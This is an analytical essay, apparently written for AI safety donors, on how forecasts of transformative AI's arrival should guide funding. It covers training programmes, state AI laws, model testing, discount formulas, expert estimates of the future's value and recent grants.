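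Todd's results justify raising the probability of short timelines for anyone still using a forecast that underestimated recent progress. But they are a poor reason to subtract another year from the November 2026 forecasts, which already account for that progress. Doing so would count the same evidence twice.

Recent trends in forecasts have also reversed quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Three months later, the group moved its forecasts earlier. In early 2026, Wiblin finished a video on why timelines were getting longer just as opinion turned the other way. A donor who had extrapolated the 2025 trend would have moved money towards long-timeline work at the wrong moment.

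Metaculus forecasts show that extrapolating a trend can be badly misleading. Over five years, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five. At that rate it would have reached zero about seven months later, but in September 2026 the site's median forecast was still more than six years away.

Forecasts can move later without any evidence that AI progress is slowing. If five years pass without transformative AI, those years are ruled out as arrival dates. With the distribution in the first row of the table, this alone would move the median from the end of 2038 to about the end of 2042.

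## How long each kind of work takes to pay off

A donor who has settled on a forecast still has to work out which projects would finish in time. Judging from past work, a research fellowship can produce results within months, while a new academic field can take about ten years to grow. Some work that donors consider near-term has taken nearly two years.

### Training programmes

BlueDot Impact runs some of the shortest training in AI safety. Its online courses take 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it doesn't define an impactful role. Many people who sign up probably already hope to work in the field, and some would have found a job without the course.

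MATS offers longer and more expensive training, in which fellows do research under an experienced mentor for 10 to 12 weeks. In 2024 MATS put the cost at about $35,000 per fellow, not counting staff time, and at $22,400 to $24,400 for each extra fellow. For autumn 2026, it offered a monthly stipend of $5,000 and a monthly computing budget of $8,000. Together, these come to about $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, meals and travel.

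MATS fellows can produce research quickly. In 2024, 36 of them continued for a four-month extension after their first ten weeks, and about 75% published something, such as a paper, a blog post or code. Many told the program that they had only begun to build momentum by the end of the ten weeks, so their first useful results came roughly seven months after they started.

Finding a steady job took longer. About five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 people who answered a survey (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and three (17%) had no job. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so.

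A larger survey covered alumni of the first four MATS programmes, which ran from late 2021 to summer 2023. In 2024, 78% of those who replied were working on alignment. That figure includes 29% who were doing research independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. At $35,000 per fellow, the cost per person working in the field would be between $39,000 and $97,000, plus staff time.

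A 2025 survey of 123 volunteers had a similar problem. Successful alumni were more likely to take part, so MATS treats the results as an upper bound.

Even if every graduate had replied, the surveys would not show how many people MATS had brought into the field. MATS selects applicants who already look promising, and 30% of the alumni who replied in 2024 said they would have come without a stipend. Such motivated people might well have entered the field without MATS. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help separate the effect of the training from that of selection, but MATS has not published such a comparison.

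Some alumni benefited mainly by publishing sooner. In the 2024 survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Kairos, which supports university groups and runs a large research training programme called SPAR, used to expect its most promising participants to take one to three years to start having an impact. It now expects five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency (Kairos, 2026). Some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to work on AI safety.

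This estimate covers only the strongest participants, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR. A donor funding a larger intake can expect the average participant to take longer, and some never to enter the field. In what it calls a shallow retrospective, Kairos also found about 80 past participants in full-time AI safety jobs. It thinks its programmes deserve most of the credit for many of these careers, but bases this partly on participants' own reports.

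### A shortage of supervisors

Short courses and fellowships mostly produce junior researchers, but the field has more trouble finding senior ones. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about their hiring needs and found that many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Even an organisation with money to hire may have to turn juniors away, because each supervisor can take on only a few before supervision gets worse.

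Meanwhile, the number of juniors is growing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Funding another fellowship place may therefore train someone whom no organisation has time to supervise.

Several of the scarce skills take years to learn. Putting safety research into practice inside AI companies requires senior software engineers, who usually have years of industry experience. Candidates for policy jobs often don't know how government works, and interviewees thought the candidates needed to work there to learn this. Employers found that three-month projects were often too short to tell whether someone could do research independently.

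Training can become outdated too. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. Someone who trains in 2027 to run other people's experiments might find few such jobs left in 2029. The interviewees thought good judgement about what to research and skill at directing AI systems would remain useful for longer.

The interviews give only a general picture, because MATS chose the participants, reported its impressions instead of counting answers, and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. Still, MATS trains juniors, so a shortage of supervisors is a somewhat awkward finding for it to report, which makes the finding easier to believe.

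### Doctorates and new fields

Fellows in the 2024 MATS extension who were considering a doctorate expected it to take three or four years, and American doctorates often take longer. A student who starts in September 2027 would finish in 2030 or 2031 at the earliest. Becoming a professor and supervising doctoral students would usually take several more years.

But doctoral students can do useful work before they graduate. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey was turning an idea from the fellowship into a doctoral project. Another planned to pause a doctorate to join an alignment team at Anthropic. A donor who funds doctoral places can therefore get some benefit within a year or two, and students can change plans if AI seems close.

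AI might also speed up research that now looks too slow. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd suggests that AI systems could compress decades of technical work into a much shorter period. Kidd sees this as a reason to begin slow research now, so that the AI systems have more to build on. But AI would have to be able to do the research, and be safe enough to trust with it, before transformative AI arrives.

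New fields take longer to pay off than individual careers. AI governance grew from Allan Dafoe's idea to hundreds of practitioners in about ten years. If "hundreds" means 300 people, the field grew by an average of 77% a year from one founder. At that steady rate, it would have had only about 17 people after five years, or 6% of its later size. If transformative AI had arrived then, most of the benefit of starting the field would have been lost.

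The real growth was probably less even, and 17 well-placed people might have achieved more than their share. Ord also chose AI governance as an example because it succeeded, so it may not be typical. Academic fields that people tried and failed to start would probably show worse results.

An established field grows by a smaller percentage each year. In a 2024 talk, Ryan Kidd put the growth of AI safety at 28% a year. At that rate a field doubles in a little under three years and grows almost twelvefold in ten. A donor who adds people to an existing field doesn't have to wait for the first few researchers to find one another, agree on problems and persuade universities that the subject is worth studying.

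### Three state laws

Lobbying for a new law is usually short-timeline work, but legislatures can be slow. The table shows dates for three recent state laws on advanced AI. The last column measures time from the month legislators filed the bill.

| Law | Bill filed | Governor signed | Main duties begin | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
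| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | February 2026, under another number | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | 11 months, or 23 for audits |

California's dates, which come from Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*, leave out an earlier failed bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a more sweeping bill than SB 53, in February 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group on how to regulate the most powerful models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener then introduced SB 53. A donor who began supporting this effort with SB 1047 waited about 23 months for a law to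 take effect.

BillTrack50 dates the Senate version of New York's RAISE Act to March 2025. Legislators passed the bill that June, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until 19 December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that by then it had changed significantly to match California's law more closely. Lobbying therefore still mattered six months after the vote. The law then gave companies another year to prepare.

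Illinois moved faster. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an AI Safety Measures Act in February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act*. In May she proposed replacing the text of SB 315, a bill about predatory loans, with an act of almost the same name. The General Assembly passed it less than three weeks later, and the governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

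Illinois may have moved quickly partly because it could follow other states. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as substantially harmonised. If the earlier laws did help Illinois, advocates who spend two years winning the first law may also make it easier to pass similar ones elsewhere.

Some of the Illinois law's most important requirements still start late. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, but large developers don't need a safety framework or an independent audit until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the text the state Senate passed, the state's first report on safety incidents is due by January 2029, almost three years after Edly-Allen filed the first bill.

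A donor who starts funding a similar campaign now could hope for a bill in early 2027 and a law that takes effect in January 2028. Any audits might start a year later. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down, so even a quick state law could come too late to affect how companies build it. Such a donor would do better to support work on existing laws, or on an executive order, which doesn't need a legislature's vote.

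### Tests of current models

Tests of AI models can give results much sooner. An experienced team with access to a model can finish many tests in weeks or months. A new team may first need a year to hire staff, as in the earlier examples, so a donor who wants results quickly should usually fund an existing team to expand.

The results can go out of date just as quickly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* suggests how often lawmakers think companies need new results. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report on the risks of using models inside the company, normally every three months. They have to review their wider safety frameworks only once a year.

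Suppose a company replaces its best model every six months, and an outside team takes two months to test each one. The team's results describe the current model for four months out of six. If the company starts releasing models every three months, the results are current for only one month out of three. To have current results two-thirds of the time again, the team would have to finish its tests in one month.

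Old test results can still be useful if the next model behaves similarly, or if they expose a problem that the company then fixes. The testers also keep their skills, and according to the MATS interviews, expertise in testing language models could help outside candidates get safety research jobs at leading AI companies. Testing teams are therefore worth considering even for a donor who expects advanced AI to arrive late.

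### The discount for finishing late

Once a donor has estimated a project's lead time, the simplest way to discount its value is by the chance that transformative AI arrives before the project is finished. If a project would be worth $10 million when complete and nothing before then, a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives first reduces its expected value to $7.2 million.

Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast gives the following discounts for projects that finish at the start of a US presidential term. The last column uses a curve fitted to Ord's forecast, as in the previous section.

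| Project finishes in | Value kept on Kokotajlo's forecast | Approximate value kept on Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 90% |
| January 2033 | 37% | 70% |
| January 2037 | 24% | 55% |

On Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that finishes in 2037 has to do three times as much good as one that finishes in 2029 to be equally valuable, compared with about 1.6 times as much on Ord's. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the forecasts use different thresholds.

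The Kokotajlo column now overstates the value of slow projects. By August his median forecast had moved to November 2028, so a project that finishes in January 2029 would keep slightly less than half its value. His colleagues' November forecasts give no reason to expect a later date.

Ord applied the same calculation to writing a book. An author needs about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and give readers time to act on it. Since Ord sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, the book keeps 80% of its value.

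Before Ord started *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, he worried that AGI might arrive too soon for the book to matter. He wrote it anyway, and has since met many people who say it inspired them to work on those threats. After it came out, he thought there was no time to write another, but he now considers that argument weaker than he had believed.

In the same essay for Forethought, Ord guesses that someone whose best project would take five to ten years should still choose it about half the time, even after allowing for AI's arrival. A person's best option is often several times better than the next one, so it can lose a third of its value and still come first. A donor can compare projects the same way. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, an institute that matures in 2033 is a better choice than a project that matures in 2029 if the institute would do at least twice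 as much good.

The discount covers only the risk that AI arrives too soon. A bill may also fail to pass, and a field may never attract researchers. If a campaign has a 40% chance of producing a law by January 2029, then on Kokotajlo's March figures its expected value is 0.4 × 0.72, or about 29%, of the law's full value.

### Benefits that continue

Many projects produce their benefits over time. A trained researcher can work every year until AI arrives, and a law can stay in force for years. The longer a project takes to prepare, the fewer useful years it has and the less likely it is to be ready in time.

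A simple way to estimate the loss is to assume that the chance of AI arriving stays the same each year. If the median arrival is m years away, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived after t years is

2^(−t/m)

With a four-year median, this means a 16% chance of arrival each year. With a 12-year median, it is about 6%.

Suppose one student trains for two years and another for six, and both then work until AI arrives. Each student's expected number of working years is the chance that AI has not arrived by the end of training, multiplied by the average wait after that. If the yearly chance of AI arriving stays constant, the average wait is about 1.44 times the median wait, however much time has already passed.

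| Median arrival | Expected working years after two years of training | Expected working years after six years of training | Six-year result as a share of two-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years away | 4.1 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 12 years away | 15.4 | 12.2 | 79% |

The student who trains for longer has to be twice as effective in each working year to achieve as much as the other if the median is four years, or 26% more effective if it is 12 years. Each extra year of training has to raise effectiveness by about 19% with the four-year median and 6% with the 12-year median.

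The calculation ignores retirement, but if both students stop work 40 years from now, the 79% falls only to 77%. The calculation also counts every year of work equally, although work just before AI arrives may be more important. With a constant yearly chance of AI arriving, the comparison stays the same even if all that matters is whether each student has finished training by then.

The same formula gives a rough discount for the other lead times.

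| Work | Lead time | Value kept with a 4-year median | Value kept with a 12-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship, to first published results | 7 months | 90% | 97% |
| State law, from filing to main duties | 11 to 23 months | 85% to 72% | 95% to 90% |
| Doctorate | 3 to 4 years | 59% to 50% | 84% to 79% |
| Book | 5 years | 42% | 75% |
| New academic field | 10 years | 18% | 56% |

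The figures for doctorates and new fields are somewhat too low, because both can produce useful work along the way. The book keeps 75% of its value here, compared with 80% in Ord's calculation, because a constant yearly chance of arrival makes arrival in the next five years slightly more likely than Ord estimates.

Differences of a few months matter mainly to donors who expect AI soon. If Kairos is right that its best participants now take about seven months to have an impact rather than two years, training them is worth 28% more to a donor whose median forecast for AI is four years away, and only 9% more if the median is 12 years away. The extra year before audits begin in Illinois removes 16% of the audits' expected years of use with the four-year median and 6% with the 12-year median.

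A donor can also use the formula to compare training juniors with training supervisors. Suppose it takes five years to turn a promising researcher into someone who can supervise others, and seven months to get a junior's first results. A year of the supervisor's work then has to be worth about 2.2 times a year of the junior's with a four-year median, and 1.3 times with a 12-year median. A supervisor who lets three more juniors do good research could easily be worth that much, so the shortage of supervisors may justify slower training even for a donor with fairly short timelines.

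The assumption of a constant yearly chance is least accurate for very slow work. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, moving a project's finish from January 2029 to January 2033 cuts its value by almost half, as the formula with a four-year median predicts. But moving it from 2033 to 2037 cuts the remaining value by only about a third, because Kokotajlo thinks that if AI hasn't arrived by 2033, it may well take much longer. For a donor who shares that view, the first few years of delay reduce a project's value the most. If a project will take seven years anyway, giving it four more to be done properly loses less value than the formula implies.

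## Expert judgements of where money does most

A donor can estimate how likely a project is to finish in time, but how much good it would then do depends on leverage, which nobody can measure before transformative AI arrives. The best substitute is a careful guess by people who have broken the question into parts. MacAskill and Taylor published one of the most detailed guesses in a January 2026 note for Forethought, which they released as rough work to get feedback.

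### Three arrival dates

MacAskill and Taylor compare futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each date is and ask how much good someone could do in each case.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies very probably builds transformative AI. The technology then improves very fast, mostly through better software. Governments and most industries still make little use of AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. People who care about AI safety own valuable shares in AI companies but have not had time to spend most of this wealth.

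In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, though China has a substantial chance of taking the lead, especially if it learns to make its own advanced chips. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as the systems of early 2026. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had almost 20 more years to think, but donors may struggle to find good projects if the field is crowded or the important decisions happen in China.

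MacAskill and Taylor also expect AI to improve more slowly if it arrives late. AI can speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to build more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these routes, and companies will probably automate it first. Also, if each improvement is hard to make, AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards. A slower transition gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI's help.

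### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

A donor can reduce the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The donor can also improve the future that people get if they avoid a takeover, for example by making it harder for a small group to stage a coup with AI. MacAskill and Taylor measure each kind of benefit as a product:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

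trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

For a grant that does both, the total benefit is

(P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

P is the chance of avoiding a takeover. V is the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale from 0 (a future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript 0 means without the grant, and 1 means with it.

Suppose P is 80% and V is 0.27. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.0027 to P × V, while raising V by 0.01 adds 0.008, about three times as much. If V were only 0.068, raising it by 0.01 would add nearly 12 times as much as raising P by one point. Someone who expects a mediocre future even without a takeover (a low V) therefore has more reason to work on the quality of that future, provided the two improvements are about equally hard to make.

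People who favour short-timeline work usually argue that an early arrival of advanced AI is more dangerous and that fewer people are preparing for it. Both points concern how much a donor can reduce the risk of AI takeover. MacAskill and Taylor add that the donor should multiply this reduction by V, the value of preventing a takeover, which may also depend on the date. For example, preventing a takeover in 2027 achieves less if a dictatorship follows.

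### Both authors' estimates

To estimate V, MacAskill and Taylor assume that almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. They then ask how likely humanity is to get past four obstacles. The first is extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The second is other catastrophes, including engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. The third is that people might lack good-enough values, meaning values that would lead to a near-best future if people reflected on them well. The fourth is that people might reflect badly, or might fail to reach agreements with others whose values differ.

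Each percentage assumes that humanity has avoided an AI takeover and passed the obstacles in the rows above, so multiplying the four gives V.

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
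| Giving power to people with good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or agreement | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, V | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

By Taylor's estimates, the future is 31% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and by MacAskill's it is 56% more valuable (29% and 54% using rounded products). Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.6 points in the 2027 scenario.

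Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the four factors multiply to 0.157. The error is still in both the version on Forethought's website and the copy on the EA Forum. With the correct figure, Taylor's 2035 future is 75% more valuable than the 2045 future, not 93%. The correction doesn't change the order of the three dates.

MacAskill's products are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only broadly utilitarian values are good enough. This hardly affects the choice between dates, because it lowers all three products by the same proportion.

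Taylor's first row combines two sets of estimates. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other country, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage and, if it gains one, about a 50% risk that a tiny group ends up in control. The combined chance of extreme concentration of power is 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. By 2035, the US coup risk falls to 10%, but China's chance of gaining the advantage rises to 30%.

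The first two rows together make the 2035 future only 4% better than the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates and 6% better by MacAskill's. Most of its advantage comes from the last two rows, which are the hardest to estimate. Taylor worries that people would hastily lock in poor values after an early arrival, and thinks liberal democracy is more likely to prevail in the 2035 scenario. But Taylor calls the numbers in these rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt especially unsure of the last one. A donor who wants to prevent disasters, and doesn't much mind whether the future is near-best or just decent, could leave out both rows and treat the 2027 and 2035 futures as about equally valuable.

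MacAskill and Taylor also left out a fifth factor, the chance of reaching a near-best future once humanity has passed all four obstacles. They had no strong view on how it depended on the date, so they set it to 1 throughout. If it were a third higher for 2027 than for 2035, it would cancel the whole difference between those years in Taylor's figures.

### Whether China gains influence

Both authors expect China's influence over AI to grow, which is the main reason their 2045 future is worse than their 2035 one. They argue that the United States now controls the supply of advanced chips, but China may learn to make them. If a late transition depends on building chip factories quickly, China's industrial strength may also give it an advantage.

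Critics ask why anyone should expect the United States to lose its lead, unless it has been lucky so far. China is investing heavily in chips, but so are the United States and its allies, and China would have to overtake all of them.

Taylor's figures can show how much depends on this premise. If China's chance of dominance stayed at 10% on every date and Taylor's American figures were unchanged, V would rise to 0.31 for 2035 and 0.19 for 2045, so 2035 would still be well ahead. But China's rise is also part of Taylor's reason for expecting worse values in 2045. If the last two rows for 2045 matched those for 2035, both futures would be worth about 0.31.

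Rejecting the premise would therefore strengthen the case for later work. On Taylor's figures, the 2035 future would be 46% rather than 31% more valuable than the 2027 one, and the value might not fall after 2035.

One could also accept that China will gain influence but doubt that this makes the future so much worse. MacAskill credits Taylor with the suggestion that AI might spread destructive ideas so effectively that only a state with tight control over information could resist them. MacAskill still thinks an open society is more likely to let the best ideas win.

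### The effect on a budget

The donor in the earlier example has $1 billion and sees a 40% chance of early arrival. If the donor only wants to prevent a takeover, each date's V can serve as its weight in the gap-filling rule. The splits below treat early arrival as the 2027 scenario and use the corrected figures.

| Late scenario and source of V | Short-timeline work | Long-timeline work |
|---|---|---|
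| Equal value on both dates | $580 million | $420 million |
| 2035, Taylor | $443 million | $557 million |
| 2035, MacAskill | $358 million | $642 million |
| 2045, Taylor | $738 million | $262 million |
| 2045, MacAskill | $599 million | $401 million |

Whether "late" means 2035 or 2045 affects the split more than whose estimates the donor uses. Correcting Taylor's arithmetic matters less. It reduces the 2045 split's allocation to short-timeline work from $800 million, based on the published 0.14, to $738 million.

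MacAskill and Taylor warn against relying on these numbers. They initially expected longer timelines to lead to a better future, but changed their minds while making the estimates. They add that they could easily have ranked the 2027 future first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on a different day.

A small change in Taylor's estimates would reverse the ranking. If the last two figures for 2027 were eight percentage points higher, at 65% and 58%, the 2027 future would come out slightly ahead of the 2035 one. If the 2027 future were in fact 31% more valuable, the reverse of Taylor's result, the best split would be $724 million for short-timeline work and $276 million for long-timeline work. A donor who had used the $443 million split would lose about 5% of the good the money could have done.

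The estimates are more useful for checking an argument than for setting exact shares. They give a donor a reason to reject the claim that short timelines must have more leverage because they are more neglected. They also show how large an advantage short-timeline work would need. But the two authors discussed the question together and credit some of their arguments to each other, so their estimates aren't independent evidence, even when they agree.

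### Different dates for donors and researchers

MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. They advise experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now to favour the early end of that range, and funders to favour dates closer to 2035. They advise anyone trying to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover to favour dates more than ten years away, such as 2045.

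The first two recommendations differ because money takes time to produce work. Counting from 2026, the growth rates discussed earlier imply that the field will have done 8 to 15 times as much work by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit of useful work cuts risk 8 to 15 times as much in the 2027 scenario. That easily outweighs the 31% to 56% higher value of the 2035 future. A researcher who can start tomorrow can achieve most of this benefit.

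A donor gets the benefit only if the grant produces work in time. At the lower ratio of 8, a dollar has equal leverage on both dates if it produces about 16% to 20% as much useful work by the end of 2027 as it could by 2035. A team that has already hired its staff could produce that much, but one that spends 2027 recruiting might not. The required share also depends on the probability of each date, and it doubles to between 33% and 39% if the later scenario is twice as likely.

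A donor who frees an experienced researcher to start next month is therefore in much the same position as the researcher. MacAskill and Taylor's advice to funders applies best to very large sums, which existing teams could not spend quickly.

MacAskill and Taylor favour later dates for work on the quality of the future because they think people are more likely to avoid an AI takeover if AI comes late. Governments and donors would have had longer to prepare. A slower transition would also help researchers use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, which works less well when each new system is far ahead of the last. However, today's AI learns from human writing, so it already understands human values fairly well, and a later technique might produce systems that don't.

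Later work might also improve the future more, but this is uncertain. Researchers have only recently begun to study some of the dangers closely, including coups that use AI, and should understand them better by 2045. However, today's safety researchers often know people at the leading AI companies or work there themselves. They would probably have less influence over a government project, and less still over one in China. The advice to favour 2045 is therefore tentative.

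When AI arrives may also affect how much money a donor has. MacAskill and Taylor think shares in today's leading AI companies are the best investment if AI arrives soon, but a long wait leaves time for a crash or for new companies to take over. Chen asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter quoted a 10% estimate from Claude and thought the chance might be higher.

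After such a fall, a donor with $1 billion in AI shares would have $200 million. Another comment on Chen's question suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding might do far less good in that world. But a donor who wants to support slow projects would still find them much harder to pay for. This is a reason to fund some long-timeline work while the shares are valuable, or to move some of the money into other investments.

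### Testing the limit on spending

In January 2026, MacAskill and Taylor thought it would be hard to find projects that could make good use of tens of billions of dollars on a short timeline. The year's grants are a partial test of that view. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the total on the website of Longview, which advises large donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June.

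Funders can therefore find hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of projects within a year. Grantees take longer to turn the money into research. Coefficient Giving recommended grants of more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three.

The largest grant also depends partly on hiring. Resolution, a new research group, explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is guaranteed, while the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient Giving took only six weeks to approve the grant, but held back the $52 million in case the team can't use it. The funder also reports more promising projects than people to work on them, which supports MacAskill and Taylor's view that talent is scarcer than money.

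Computing power may be the quickest thing to buy. Resolution plans to use AI models for part of its theoretical research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. It argues that the best models can now make meaningful progress on this research. MacAskill and Taylor expected donors to have more opportunity to hire AI workers if AI came late and improved slowly. If AI can already do useful safety research in 2026, short-timeline work can use more money than they assumed.

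Still, $1 billion is a small part of the sum they had in mind. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of money at $40 billion a year, which depends on two stock-market listings. If Coefficient Giving's commitments kept growing at their 2026 rate, they would take about three and a half years to reach that level. The 2026 grants are good evidence that a donor with $10 million, or even $200 million, can find short-timeline work to fund, but they provide little evidence about a donor with $10 billion.

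### Delaney's reasons for each side

Delaney instead lists reasons for favouring early or late dates, without giving them numbers. The reasons for favouring early dates include neglectedness, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, and the ease of moving to long-timeline work later if AI has not arrived. Delaney adds that people can predict AI development better over the next few years than over the next 20 (the nearsightedness problem, here applied to donors), so they are more likely to choose useful work when planning for early dates.

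The last reason to favor short-timeline work is that most of the risk may come from AI arriving early. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time, while late arrival has an 80% chance and would cause one 5% of the time. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points to the total risk and late arrival contributes 4, so early arrival accounts for 60% of the risk despite being a quarter as likely.

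Delaney's first reason for favouring late dates is that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. Serial work, such as building a movement or negotiating some international agreements, may also need a long time to succeed. Finally, politics may become more favourable. A donor who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI might prefer work that produces results under a later president, although the recent state laws show that advocates don't always need the federal government.

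Another reason applies to people who think a catastrophe very likely. If humanity has almost no chance after an early arrival, work on a late one may be the only work with a real prospect of success. This seems to contradict the argument about where the danger is, but both can follow from the S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model. On that curve, a little extra preparation raises the chance of success, s, in proportion to

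s × (1 − s)

The effect is largest when s is 50% and very small near 0% or 100%. The donor in the example puts the chance of success at 70% after an early arrival and 95% after a late one. The formula gives 0.21 for early and 0.0475 for late, so the same preparation helps about 4.4 times as much in the early scenario. The early scenario is still slightly ahead after each value is multiplied by its scenario's probability, 20% for early and 80% for late.

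A more pessimistic donor might give success a 1% chance if AI arrives early and a 10% chance if it arrives late. The results are then about 0.01 and 0.09, so preparation helps nine times as much in the late scenario, or 36 times as much after weighting by each scenario's probability. Two donors with the same timelines can therefore choose opposite sides because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

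Delaney thinks the reasons for prioritising short timelines are a little stronger, but that people should still specialise. Staff at leading AI companies and officials in important government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. This fits MacAskill and Taylor's distinction between people who can act now and funders whose money takes time to have an effect.

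A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought goes further, recommending that most people focus on short timelines. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They also expect work aimed at short timelines to be useful on long ones more often than the reverse. Their main doubt is about work to improve the long-run future, which might have more leverage on longer timelines.

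People also disagree about whether short-timeline or long-timeline work is neglected. Ord thinks professionals working on AI are already hedging strongly against an early arrival. Another commenter on the essay replies that research reports on problems other than alignment almost never cover how to solve those problems in time if AI came soon. A reader of the EA Forum copy of MacAskill and Taylor's note has the impression that the field gives too little priority to medium and long timelines. Delaney suggests finding out how much effort currently goes towards each range of arrival dates, which would help settle the disagreement.

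One of Delaney's readers asked for a table of specific projects and dates, with a rough judgement of leverage for each. Delaney's own examples are a starting point for that table.

| Work | Timelines on which Delaney thinks it can matter |
|---|---|
| Policy and governance inside AI companies | Very short |
| US government policy | Almost all |
| Policy in middle powers, and domestic policy in China | Medium and long |
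| Building careers and growing the AI safety community | Medium to long |

US government policy is the only entry that covers nearly every date, so it may suit a donor who is very unsure about timelines. Delaney's worry about the current administration also applies most strongly to this work. A donor could fund it now for its possible early effects while choosing organisations likely to keep their influence after January 2029.

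## What funders have done

Delaney suggests finding out how much effort already goes towards each range of arrival dates. Funders could supply much of the answer, but none of the large ones appears to publish a budget divided by timeline. Their grants, staff and public statements give only indirect evidence of the dates they have in mind.

### Coefficient Giving's bets

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

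Shorter timelines explain part of this growth. The head of the foundation's AI safety grants now expects transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress, AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI. But the foundation also expects other donors soon and wants organisations to be ready for their money. That would be a reason to grow even if transformative AI were 15 years away, so the larger budget doesn't prove that the foundation is betting more on short timelines.

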